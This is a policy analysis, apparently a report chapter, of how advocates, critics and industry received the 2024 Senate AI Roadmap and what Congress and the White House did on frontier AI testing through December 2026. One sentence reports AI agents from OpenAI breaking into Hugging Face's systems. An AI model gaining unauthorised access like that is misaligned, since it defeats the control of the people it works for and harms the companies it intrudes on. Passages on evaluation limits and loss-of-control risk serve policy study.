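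Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), a Washington AI policy advocacy group, praised the roadmap on the day it appeared as "an important step forward". A week later the group held an event at the Capitol with three House members and Senators Young and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. The praise may have been sincere, but it is weak evidence of what the group's staff thought, because a group that wants senators to come to its events has a reason to be polite about their work.

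The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, covered the roadmap that month in *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, titled "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient". The title referred to promises that 16 technology organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had just made at a summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their models and set thresholds for severe ones. The same objection applies to the roadmap's request that companies test their systems, because that testing would also be voluntary.

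### Why Zvi called it a win

Zvi was dismayed that the senators left out extinction and loss of control, and he found it scary that they seemed to treat these as subjects nobody should name. But after reading the whole document, he wrote that he found it hard "not to consider this a win", and that "at bare minimum, it is not a loss".

His main reason was that the roadmap included the policies he considered most important, under ordinary names. He listed eight, from export controls on AI systems to a study of AGI and its risks. He also argued that people could support these policies without believing in extinction risk. A government that worries only about terrorists and hostile armies has good reason to check models for weapons knowledge and protect them from theft. If it also feared extinction, he wrote, its actions would change a bit, "but not all that much, especially not yet".

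This is convincing for most of Bourgon's list, but less so for his long-term goal, an international agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI, because a government would have little reason to sign one unless it feared losing control of such AI.

Zvi guessed that the senators were split. He thought at least one person involved had cared about existential risk and got a good deal into the text, while others had been sceptical enough to keep the phrase itself out. He said he had no experience of reading such documents. Young's own account partly fits the guess. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Washington Post reported that Young said the group had embraced vagueness where it was necessary to reach agreement. But he was speaking about the roadmap in general, so his remark does not show that the group disagreed about existential risk.

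Zvi's summary makes the proposals look firmer than they are. For example, he listed "Requiring safety testing of frontier models before release", when the senators had only asked committees to work out what would justify such a requirement. He knew this, and elsewhere described the whole document as encouraging another group to consider maybe someone doing something. He called it a win because the issues he cared about were on the agenda, and he thought one of the biggest dangers was that they would "get lost in the shuffle".

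His other large worry was the senators' reliance on evaluations. He expected tests to work fairly well on a model similar to one already well understood, because testers can estimate the upper limit of its abilities. He would not trust a clean result from a model trained with so much compute that it might have abilities no earlier model had. Testers cannot write questions about abilities nobody has thought of, and they may not be able to judge the answers of a model smarter than they are. For such models he wanted a mixture of methods and extreme caution, and he wrote that beyond a certain point nobody knows how to proceed safely.

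If he is right, regulation based on tests would be least reliable for the models Bourgon feared most, and regulators might need proxies such as compute more as models advance. The senators expected to need such proxies only until tests improved.

Zvi reported similar observations from two other readers who approved of parts of the roadmap. Peter Wildeford, a researcher who follows AI policy, thought the most important fact was that the senators had chosen a capabilities-based approach, which puts a huge burden on evaluations. He connected this with the proposed money for NIST, which would develop many of the tests, and for BIS, the export-control bureau. Tim Fist, who works on policy for AI chips, was excited by measures including security mechanisms on chips. Zvi gave each of them only a sentence or two, so their overall verdicts are unclear from his account.

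The roadmap's treatment of liability disappointed some specialists. Hopkins, the Johns Hopkins adviser who had praised the focus on capabilities, told Frazier that uncertainty about who is liable for a model's biological capabilities may be holding back innovation. She thought a law giving responsible developers some protection could speed it up. Casey Mock of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology, told Roll Call he hoped committees would give liability "the attention it deserves".

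### Evidence of private disappointment

Although the senators adopted none of the binding rules that Bourgon, Russell, Bengio and Tegmark had asked for, the public statements give little evidence that safety advocates who had worked quietly with Senate offices felt let down. Green-Lowe said openly that he was disappointed, but his group had not been at the forums. Tegmark, who had attended, wanted more but did not complain that anyone had misled him.

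Miller and Hendrix collected 20 statements about the roadmap, and none came from Bourgon, Russell, Bengio, Arnold or any group that works mainly on catastrophic risk. They wrote that they could not include everything, so these people may have commented elsewhere, and their absence does not show that they were satisfied. Any private disappointment among them can only be inferred from the difference between what they requested and what the roadmap says. Most of the participants who said publicly that they felt cheated had other concerns.

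### Civil rights and accountability groups

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Lazzaro reported that Venkatasubramanian felt "betrayed" because he and other AI ethics specialists had taken part in good faith despite fearing that industry would capture the process. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint and attended the forum on innovation, called the roadmap "too flimsy to protect our values". Haven, who had argued at the eighth forum for starting with present harms, described it as a "warmed-over white paper".

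Most of these critics objected that the senators had promised money to the industry while offering the public little protection. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said the senators had built a treadmill instead of a roadmap. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union gave the example of tenant-screening software, which can attach another person's criminal or eviction record to an applicant with a similar name. He said Black and Latino people suffer most from these errors, and complained that the senators had merely acknowledged that "some have concerns" about bias.

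Venzke's "merely" is a little unfair, because the senators also wrote that existing law applies to AI and asked committees to look for gaps in it and draft language to close them. But they did not call for the legal duties he wanted, such as audits for discrimination and a human alternative for people an algorithm rejects.

Zvi, who supports rules for frontier models, read the same passages as a serious threat to companies. The senators had refused to make an exception for opaque systems, so a firm that cannot explain how its software reaches a decision could be breaking existing law. They also suggested that committees consider requiring "reasonable steps" to protect children. He advised small companies to worry more about provisions like these than about rules on catastrophic risk, which would probably never apply to them. His reading is compatible with Venzke's, since Venzke looked for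 new duties and found none, while Zvi considered how much existing duties could harm companies.

Some critics were milder than others. Maya Wiley, the president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who had taken part in the forums, called the roadmap "a first small step" but criticised its emphasis on industry. Public Citizen's *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act* says the senators highlighted the issues well but, with few exceptions, proposed no specific solutions. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the real test was whether the four senators would now help to pass the parts about guardrails. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI specialist who had briefed the group, told Roll Call that she had expected the shortcomings. She said the roadmap was a guidance document written for senators who mostly faced re-election,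 and she doubted the group could have advanced a specific bill that year. She still thought it should have dealt with AI in criminal justice and with apps that track women's health.

### The charge of stalling and the shadow report

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West direct the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of AI companies. They said that the nine forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" that diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process that industry dominated.

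On 20 May AI Now and 12 other groups replied to the senators with a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024). It links to 206 resources on the harms of AI, sorted under 11 headings that include racial justice, immigration, labour, competition and climate change. EPIC (2024), a privacy group that contributed to it, counted 52 other organisations and advocates behind it. The report does not analyse the roadmap in any depth, on the grounds that it was "futile to engage with the product" of the senators' process. Hendrix (2024) interviewed four of its authors in *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*. One of them, Cynthia Conti-Cook of the Surveillance Resistance Lab, told him that companies had bought "a crucial period of time in which Congress could have acted".

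Critics who charged that industry had bought influence cited lobbying and campaign money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had spent about $64 million on federal lobbying in the previous year. Schumer had taken more than $780,000 in contributions from the technology sector, and in 2022 he had not brought antitrust bills against the largest companies to the floor. This is reason for suspicion, but it does not show that he held the forums to delay regulation, and committees kept working while the forums met. Organisations outside the technology industry also lobbied. Roll Call, using data from the research group OpenSecrets, reported that the number of organisations lobbying on AI rose from 158 to 460 in 2023, and that they included AARP, which represents older Americans.

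It is easier to argue that the forums caused delay unintentionally. Nasser Eledroos of Color of Change, a racial justice group that had attended one forum, pointed out to Hendrix that Schumer had just called the committee chairs together to urge them to move AI bills. He asked why that could not have happened seven or eight months earlier. Nothing in the Senate's rules required Schumer to wait for the roadmap, but an earlier meeting would have mattered only if some bill could have won 60 votes in 2023, which is uncertain.

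Some of the shadow report's claims are stronger than the evidence. It calls the forums "industry-dominated", which fits the first forum better than all nine together. The report puts the technology industry's share across the nine at 41 per cent. It also says the environmental effects of AI were "entirely left out of the conversation", although the senators asked committees to look at how much energy AI uses. The report was right about competition, since the senators said almost nothing about the market power of the largest companies. Myers West expected those companies to receive much of the new research money.

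None of the 11 headings is about catastrophic risk, and at least one author thought discussion of it had done harm. Paromita Shah, the executive director of Just Futures Law, which works on immigration, said that the debate had been "stuck in a conversation about existential threats" and about whether AI would turn into the Terminator. She said nobody had dealt with what the government was buying and who would oversee it. Her complaint about public debate has some force for 2023, but it does not explain the roadmap, which gave catastrophic risk little space.

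The two camps did agree on one rule. Kak and Myers West, who were concerned about discrimination and abuse of market power, asked for laws that make companies show a product is safe before they release it. Russell, who was concerned about systems that copy themselves, had told the eighth forum much the same thing. Hendrix asked whether the senators had replied to the shadow report, and Myers West said they had not.

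### Cowen, Thierer and Mittelsteadt

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, drew the broadest conclusion from the roadmap. "May 2024 will be remembered as the month that the AI safety movement died," he wrote in a Bloomberg column, which The Irish Times reprinted as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). He announced the column on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in a post titled *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024).

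Cowen thought that the AI safety movement had peaked with the pause letter of March 2023. The senators wanted a great deal of federal support for research and an American lead over China, which he took to mean that lawmakers preferred the risks of American AI to those of Chinese AI without an American rival. He also noted that share prices were at record highs, that leading scientific journals were not publishing models of an AI apocalypse, and that the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter, now predicted only modest economic effects. Cowen did not think that any of this made AI less safe, because in his view engineers make technology safer by releasing it, watching what goes wrong and improving it, as people had done with computers and the printing press.

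He correctly described the senators' enthusiasm for research and American leadership, but he did not mention their requests on AGI, testing before release, export controls or classified models. He also cited share prices, which are weak evidence about a small chance of extinction because an investor who foresaw it could not expect to profit. Learning from mistakes, as he proposed, works when people survive the mistakes and can correct them, but the advocates at the eighth forum were worried about mistakes that nobody could correct. He named pending state bills, including a Californian one on advanced systems, as the biggest obstacle to AI development, which fits poorly with his claim that the movement was dead.

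Zvi wrote in his weekly digest, *AI #65*, that "rarely has timing" of such a claim been worse. The 16 companies signed their safety commitments in Seoul that month. The movement was still active in September 2026, when Tegmark's institute was responding to a joint statement by heads of state that called for control of frontier models.

According to Zvi, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was also pleased that the senators had not named existential risk or asked for a new agency. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* cites his point that the senators had largely avoided mandatory licences and audits, and calls this a positive development. Thierer was right about the agency and the licences. He also saw no attack on open-source models, but he overlooked what classification or export controls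 would do to them.

Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, objected to those same measures. He liked the plans for training and for measuring AI's economic effects. But he told Miller and Hendrix that "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks" had shaped several provisions, including new powers over exports and the idea of treating models like nuclear secrets.

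Thierer and Mittelsteadt, critics of regulation with similar politics, reached nearly opposite views of how much fears of catastrophe had influenced the senators. Thierer based his view on words missing from the roadmap, while Mittelsteadt looked at the measures it contained. Mittelsteadt's reading is closer to Zvi's, although he regretted what Zvi welcomed. But Mittelsteadt's reading is only partly right. The senators justified secrecy and export controls by the danger of an adversary acquiring a powerful system, an ordinary national security concern, and they asked for frameworks and studies rather than new powers.

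### The welcome from industry

Business groups mostly liked the roadmap. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, said his company would "help bring this roadmap to life". BSA, a trade group that represents more than 40 companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, told Roll Call that it welcomed both the focus on innovation and the call for a federal privacy law. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, was glad to find no "AI scaremongering" and no single federal regulator. TechNet, a group of technology executives, was more careful and said addressing the "genuine risks" of AI was crucial to its progress.

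The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, gave the most specific reasons. Richards (2024) listed the recommendations the Chamber had already asked for, including shared computing power for researchers, funding for the CHIPS and Science Act, a search for gaps in existing law and easier immigration for skilled workers. The Chamber's reservations were that the senators offered no cohesive international strategy and did not explain how the government would find enough experts. Safety advocates had reason to share both, since a government that tests frontier models needs people who understand them.

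Venkatasubramanian found it telling that the groups celebrating the roadmap had always opposed any governance of AI. That is true of some of them, but Tegmark, who wanted a regulator to license the most capable systems, also praised it, as did BSA, which wanted a privacy law. Omaar, who had attended the eighth forum as a sceptic, approved because she thought the roadmap would help the country avoid Europe's mistakes. She accepted that some problems might need new regulations, but expected Congress could handle many of them with guidelines and incentives.

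Some supporters of free markets disliked the roadmap for its spending. *Senate's AI Roadmap Released*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, calls it "empty of much actual content". Green-Lowe had made a similar criticism for the opposite reason. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board, as Zvi quoted it, called the plan a pork barrel. It cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that private AI investment in the United States would reach $82 billion the next year, more than twice China's. The board granted Schumer's point that AI changes too quickly to regulate easily, but asked why Washington then needed to subsidise it. Zvi mostly agreed that subsidies were unnecessary, except for safety work, where he thought there was a case that the market would invest too little.

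## What Congress did with the recommendations

As of 4 December 2026, two and a half years after the roadmap, no federal statute required anyone to evaluate a frontier model before its release. Congress had passed none of the bills written for that purpose, and most of the roadmap's other requests on catastrophic risk had stalled in committee or soon after leaving it. The annual defence bills went further than other legislation.

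| Roadmap request | Main measure | Furthest stage | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing for researchers | CREATE AI Act | Committee approval in both chambers, 2024 | House committee approval again, no floor vote |
| Support for the US AI Safety Institute | Future of AI Innovation Act | Senate calendar, December 2024 | New version in a Senate committee |
| A rule on testing before release | Several bills and drafts | Committee referral | All still proposals |
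| $32 billion a year outside defence | Emergency appropriation | None | No such law |
| Analysis of AGI | Defence act for fiscal 2026 | Law, December 2025 | A Pentagon steering committee |
| Export controls on AI models | Commerce Department rule | Publication, January 2025 | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| Security mechanisms on chips | Chip Security Act | Leaders' agreement to add it to the defence bill | Awaiting final votes |
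| Classification of powerful models | None | No committee vote on any bill | No change |

### Why the 2024 bills ran out of time

Young's Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178, April 2024) had the best chance of giving the government a permanent body for testing AI. It would authorize the US AI Safety Institute and create test beds with the national laboratories, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Cantwell, Young, Blackburn, and Hickenlooper Unveil AI Innovation Act* (2024). The institute existed only because the Commerce Department had set it up after President Biden's executive order, so a later administration could change or close it without asking Congress.

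The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists nine sponsors, four of them Republicans. They include Schumer, Young and Rounds, three of the four members of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. In the roadmap, however, the working group had endorsed only the bill's research prizes.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024, according to LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. Before the bill could go to the full Senate, the committee's chair, Washington Democrat Maria Cantwell, had to report it by formally sending over the final text. She did so on 18 December, according to FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, almost five months after the vote and 16 days before the 118th Congress ended.

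Other AI bills had similar histories. The Commerce Committee approved the CREATE AI Act on the same July day, and the House Science Committee approved it in September. Axios (2024) reported that the bill was ready for the floor in both chambers, but neither voted on it. The PREPARED for AI Act, which would make federal agencies assess the risks of AI systems they buy, reached the Senate calendar on 16 December, according to The Lobby News' *PREPARED for AI Act*.

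A bill that arrives so late can realistically pass in two ways. One is unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip debate if nobody objects. A single senator can block this by telling the leadership in advance that they will object, which is known as a hold. The other way is to attach the bill to a larger one that Congress has to pass. The Senate passed one such bill, the annual defence bill, on 18 December, the day S. 4178 reached the calendar. That same day, President-elect Donald Trump and Elon Musk publicly opposed a long year-end spending bill, and Congress replaced it with a much shorter one that had little room for additions.

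The last recorded action on S. 4178 is its placement on the Senate calendar. The record doesn't show whether a senator placed a hold on the bill or the sponsors never asked for a vote. Lack of time is enough to explain the outcome. Schumer, a sponsor of the bill, controlled the floor until January, but after the election he spent much of the remaining time confirming Biden's judges.

The November 2024 election also gave opponents a reason to wait. Republicans won the presidency and 53 Senate seats and kept the House. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, and he did so on his first day in office. Ted Cruz of Texas would replace Cantwell as chair of the Commerce Committee. A Republican who disliked a body that Biden had created could get a better deal by waiting a month. This explanation is an inference from the senators' incentives, since there was no vote and they didn't have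 to give their reasons.

The Romney group introduced its bill even later, on 19 December. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616, would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office. Like the framework it grew out of, it did not cover loss of control. FedScoop reported that a Senate-confirmed under secretary would lead the office, which would write a "take-home test" for developers to check their own systems for extreme risks.

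In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, Jason Green-Lowe called Romney's bill the first federal bill to provide for "robust oversight of frontier AI systems". But Romney was about to retire, and the sponsors cannot have expected a vote. Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists only two actions, introduction and referral to the Commerce Committee on the same day, so at best the bill gave later senators text to reuse.

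### The Safety Institute and the money

In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Axios, *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, 2026). Because no statute protected the institute, he did not need Congress's permission. The centre still tested models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies, but Lutnick also told it to guard American firms against foreign rules he considered burdensome. The change was less drastic than the loss of the word "safety" suggests, but the centre now had to test companies' models while promoting their interests abroad.

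On 26 February 2026, Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill as S. 3952, which would authorize CAISI to promote voluntary standards, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the bill was again referred to the Commerce Committee. Modern Action, a bill-tracking site, lists an order for a corrected reprint as the latest action. The bill would give CAISI a legal basis but would not require any company to submit a model to it.

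In a statement included in *Future of AI Innovation* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), the Software & Information Industry Association supported the bill and said that NIST, the centre's parent agency, lacked resources. Staffing is part of the problem. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. According to the committee, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed an amendment to let "the Center" (probably CAISI) hire enough technical experts to do its job, then withdrew it. A testing body without experts could do little even if Congress made testing compulsory.

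The CREATE AI Act did better than most proposals. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB2385*), along with nine other AI bills (House Science Committee, *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*). The bill would make permanent a shared research resource that the National Science Foundation had by then piloted for two years (MacKenzie, *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*). The committee had also approved the bill in 2024, without result. By mid-September 2026, none of the committee's AI bills from that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

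Congress did not provide the $32 billion a year for AI that the roadmap called for, nor did it pass the emergency appropriation that the working group wanted. In March 2025 it kept most agencies at roughly their 2024 budgets for the rest of the fiscal year, which ruled out a large increase in the first full budget after the roadmap. The senators' goal was more than three times the entire 2024 budget of the National Science Foundation, which was about $9 billion.

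The largest request for AI funding in 2026 was for the military. The Trump administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It wanted the money through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House appropriators called the administration's overall reliance on this route "risky and uncoordinated". Even if Congress grants the full amount, the money will not count towards the roadmap's goal, which excluded defence. The senators' request for research money, their easiest, did no better than their requests about testing.

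### The 2025 vote on state laws

While Congress did nothing, several states wrote their own AI laws, and technology companies began to ask for one national rule. In May 2025 the House passed a reconciliation bill on taxes and spending that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Cruz rewrote this moratorium as a condition for states to receive federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then moved to strike it, and on 1 July the Senate agreed, 99 to 1.

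The moratorium had not been in the roadmap, and the vote was not an endorsement of safety rules. Blackburn, for example, wanted to protect a Tennessee law on imitations of musicians' voices, and many governors objected to losing power. But the vote changed the bargaining over the roadmap's request for a testing rule. In 2024, companies that disliked federal regulation could get what they wanted if Congress passed nothing. A year later they wanted protection from fifty sets of state rules, which only Congress could reliably give them. Senators who wanted a federal duty on developers could now offer that protection in exchange.

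In December 2025, Trump tried to get the same result without legislation by ordering federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, responded that an executive order cannot block states. The order could lead to lawsuits over state laws, but it could not replace those laws with a national safety standard.

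Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework had proposed licences, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that released such a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. These provisions would settle the questions the working group had left open. Unlike Romney's bill, it also named loss of control among the dangers to study. It went to committee and later attracted less attention. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier bills in December 2026 and did not include this one.

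### AGI, chips and secrecy in the defence bills

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so members try to attach other measures to it. The roadmap's national security requests had their best chance of passing as part of that bill.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, passed in December 2024, made it national policy to require human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is close to the roadmap's interest in keeping a "human in the loop". The act for fiscal 2026 came closer to the roadmap's request on AGI. It required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must track technologies that could lead to AGI and propose how the Pentagon should evaluate and control systems more advanced than any existing one. These duties fall on the Pentagon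 and concern its own use of AI.

The working group also wanted a definition of AGI, but Congress has not adopted one. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence", which they defined partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The definition would be hard to apply, since existing systems already exceed people at some mental tasks and do worse at others.

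Trump made the vocabulary more confusing on 29 September by ordering agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has, for now, the same legal meaning as the old one, so a spam filter can count as super intelligence in federal correspondence. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress can adopt. A definition that covers all AI would not help a committee write a rule for the most capable systems.

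Congress was about to go beyond the roadmap on chips. The working group had asked whether on-chip security mechanisms were feasible. The Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad, to keep them from being diverted to countries like China. Eastland wrote in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia and other companies had called such tracking untested and perhaps impossible. In the week of the final negotiations, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its own location-tracking software, which weakens that objection. The act would not require more ambitious mechanisms that make chips log training runs or switch themselves off.

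The Chip Security Act advanced mainly because of a scandal in November 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer under investigation for getting restricted chips to China. Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported chip restrictions in the defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In early December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the act and two other bills on chip exports. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had already passed their versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The final text still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had got a different chip measure removed at the same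 stage.

The Commerce Department used its existing powers to carry out the request on export controls for models, without waiting for a committee to draw up the framework. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it published a rule that required permission to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The rule exempted open models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

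No committee voted on a bill to classify powerful models. The closest step was a June 2026 order under which the government keeps its cyber tests for AI models secret, while the models stay in private hands.

### Voluntary testing in 2026

That order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", was the executive branch's answer to the working group's question to committees about when the government should evaluate a model before release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how the administration responded after Anthropic's Mythos model showed that AI could find and exploit serious software flaws. A developer may submit a model to the government. Officials test its cyber abilities against a secret benchmark, and the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer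 gives the government access for up to 30 days before letting other trusted partners use it. Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days.

The trigger is what the model can do, as the roadmap had recommended. But the tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus would not qualify without unusual hacking skill.

Trump had postponed signing an almost identical order in May after pressure from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, they reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". The final text rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

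Even so, some observers thought the system worked like a licence. The title of Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it "de facto" licensing. Conner pointed out in October that the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Hashim and colleagues described approval before release as the administration's current approach. Whatever the order says, a company might well hesitate to release a model that officials had asked it to hold. But a company that refused would not break any law, and a president could end the arrangement with a new order.

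In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and by September several heads of AI companies had called for slower development. WLRN reported that Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". He responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that he and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September.

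The companies agreed to four layers of control, summarized in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Internal controls should track dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry, and stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor does so independently, and a board committee reviews the audits and makes the company fix problems. The signatories promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026 and to hold the first committee meetings by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

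The accord places more demands on companies than the roadmap, which encouraged testing but did not mention models that gain access on their own or a board committee with a duty to act on test results. But Baker Botts found no formal enforcement mechanism in the accord, and Trump called it only "morally binding". It also does not cover developers that did not sign, the kind of gap Schumer had warned about in 2023.

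Existing law remained the only source of penalties. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several AI companies, and the administration's new Super Intelligence Force began considering how to use current liability law against them. Both efforts fit the roadmap's reliance on existing law, but such cases are normally brought after harm occurs and do not require testing before release.

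### The frontier bills and the midterms

In the House, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft in June, the first bipartisan attempt of 2026 to impose a duty on developers. Saxena reported that they split it into 11 bills because a single bill might have gone to eight committees. The working group had not solved this jurisdiction problem.

The part on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. Developers of frontier models would have to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations review their work. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. In return, the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. Senate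 negotiators were working on a draft that would similarly override state AI laws in exchange for a legal duty of care and federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

None of this could pass before the elections. The House had one week of work left in September. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut". Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

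The elections changed the terms again. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues reported, and an NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on more than half of voters. Trahan rewrote the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. By 4 December there were three serious frontier bills, by Hashim's count, and none would override stronger state laws:

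| Bill | Who checks the model | Main power over developers | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Trahan, Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without federal approval | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Binding standards, power to block release and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House |

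All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE draft is closest to what Bengio had asked for in 2023, because evaluators would also test models that a company uses only internally. Most of its rules would take effect 18 months after passage, which Hashim considered a very long wait. He also wrote, correctly, that the texts turned vague statements into concrete duties, which the roadmap had not done. But a discussion draft is at an earlier stage than Romney's bill was in 2024.

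The new Congress will meet in January 2027. Democrats re-elected Schumer as their Senate leader on 1 December, so he will again decide what reaches the floor. His rival Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee on AI, and Schumer had not said whether he would support one. Lau and colleagues noted that some incoming House chairs were already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdictions. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who will probably chair it, published a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks. With 56 seats, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to end debate on a bill, and Trump could veto any bill that passed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that divided government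 makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Laws that match the roadmap

A few enacted provisions resemble the working group's requests, but Congress may not have passed them because of the roadmap. The nuclear provision had an earlier source, a 2023 proposal by members of both parties to bar AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, a subject the working group had asked committees to consider. Its sponsors, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were not in the working group, and real cases involving teenage girls are enough to explain why it passed.

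The Pentagon's committee on AGI is the provision most likely to have come from the roadmap, which was one of the few official documents asking Congress to prepare for AGI in May 2024. But the provision became law 19 months later, when AI companies were openly saying that they were building AGI and defence committees had their own reasons to ask what that would mean for the armed forces. If the Chip Security Act passes, the smuggling cases will help explain why. The roadmap may have helped advance some of these ideas, but no enacted provision can be traced to it with confidence, and no enacted provision requires a developer to test a frontier model.

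## What the seats at the forums won

Congress has passed no law requiring the testing of frontier models that some forum guests asked for, though those guests may have won something smaller. Five guests made most of the case for acting on catastrophic risk: Bourgon, Russell and Bengio at the eighth forum, Tegmark at the second and Arnold at the sixth. Each submitted a written statement, so readers can compare their requests with the roadmap that the four senators published.

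A request succeeded in the text if the senators repeated it in the roadmap, and in effect if somebody then had to act on it, for example if a company had to run a test or an agency had to hire inspectors. A request could succeed in the text without succeeding in effect, because the roadmap did not commit anyone to anything.

### Twenty requests

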